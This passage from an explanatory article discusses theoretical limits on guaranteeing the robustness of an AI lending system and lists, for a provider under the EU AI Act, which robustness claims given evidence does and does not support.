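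They warn that no algorithm can always determine whether rounding changes the answer to the original problem. If the lender rounds ratios to two decimal places, it will approve a ratio of 0.404 although the exact rule refuses it. A program that reads the digits of a real number can't always tell whether rounding that number changes the decision. The theorem needs an exception for rules that already depend only on the rounded number, such as a bank policy that uses incomes in whole dollars, because rounding again changes nothing.

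Boche and colleagues also ask whether a system could detect its own errors and refer those cases to a person. They show that for some problems no algorithm can flag exactly the inputs on which another algorithm is wrong. A flag that sometimes raises a false alarm is still possible. For example, a program could read the ratio to within 0.0001, refer the applicant to staff if the result is within 0.001 of 0.4, and decide all other cases itself. It always stops, and every decision it makes follows the exact rule.

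The paper acknowledges that its notion of trustworthiness is strict and that its results depend on how the problem is described. Its theorems show that some perfect guarantees are impossible for real-number inputs, but they don't show that a lender can't comply with the AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of robustness rather than correct answers for every real number.

### What a provider can truthfully claim

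A provider can make useful claims about robustness if it states what it checked, which changes it considered and how certain the result is. The table gives examples of claims that the evidence supports and similar claims that it doesn't support. The first four rows are about a system, and the others are about a single decision.

| Evidence | Justified claim | Unjustified claim |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor compared 1,500 pairs of similar applications and raised no alarm | "Both applicants received the same decision in all 1,500 pairs." | "The system always treats similar applicants alike." |
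| The lender ran the system on every income from $39,999 to $60,001 with an empty text field, and neighbours always agreed | "For incomes from $40,000 to $60,000 with no text, a one-dollar change never alters the decision." | "The system is robust." |
| Decisions for 3,000 randomly chosen applicants were all robust | "We are 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of applicants from this population get a decision that isn't robust." | "No applicant's decision depends on a small change." |
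| The developer assessed the network using ISO/IEC 24029-2 | "We used formal methods to check this property on these inputs, with these results." | "The standard guarantees that our system is robust." |
| A sound verifier certified a refusal for income changes of up to $1,000 | "No change in income of up to $1,000 would have reversed this refusal, if everything else stayed the same." | "This refusal was correct." |
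| A search tried 10,000 variations of an application | "None of the 10,000 variations we tried changed the decision." | "No variation would change the decision." |
| A verifier ran out of time | "We don't know whether this decision is robust." | "This decision is fragile." |
| Randomised smoothing produced a certificate | "The smoothed system's decision is certified within this radius, by a method with an error rate of at most 0.1% per attempt." | "The original system's decision is certain to be robust within this radius." |

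The provider should also record which version of the system each claim is about. After retraining the system, the provider needs new evidence before repeating a claim about the system as a whole. A certificate for a past refusal remains valid because it concerns the version that refused the applicant, and she may need it if she contests the decision a year later.
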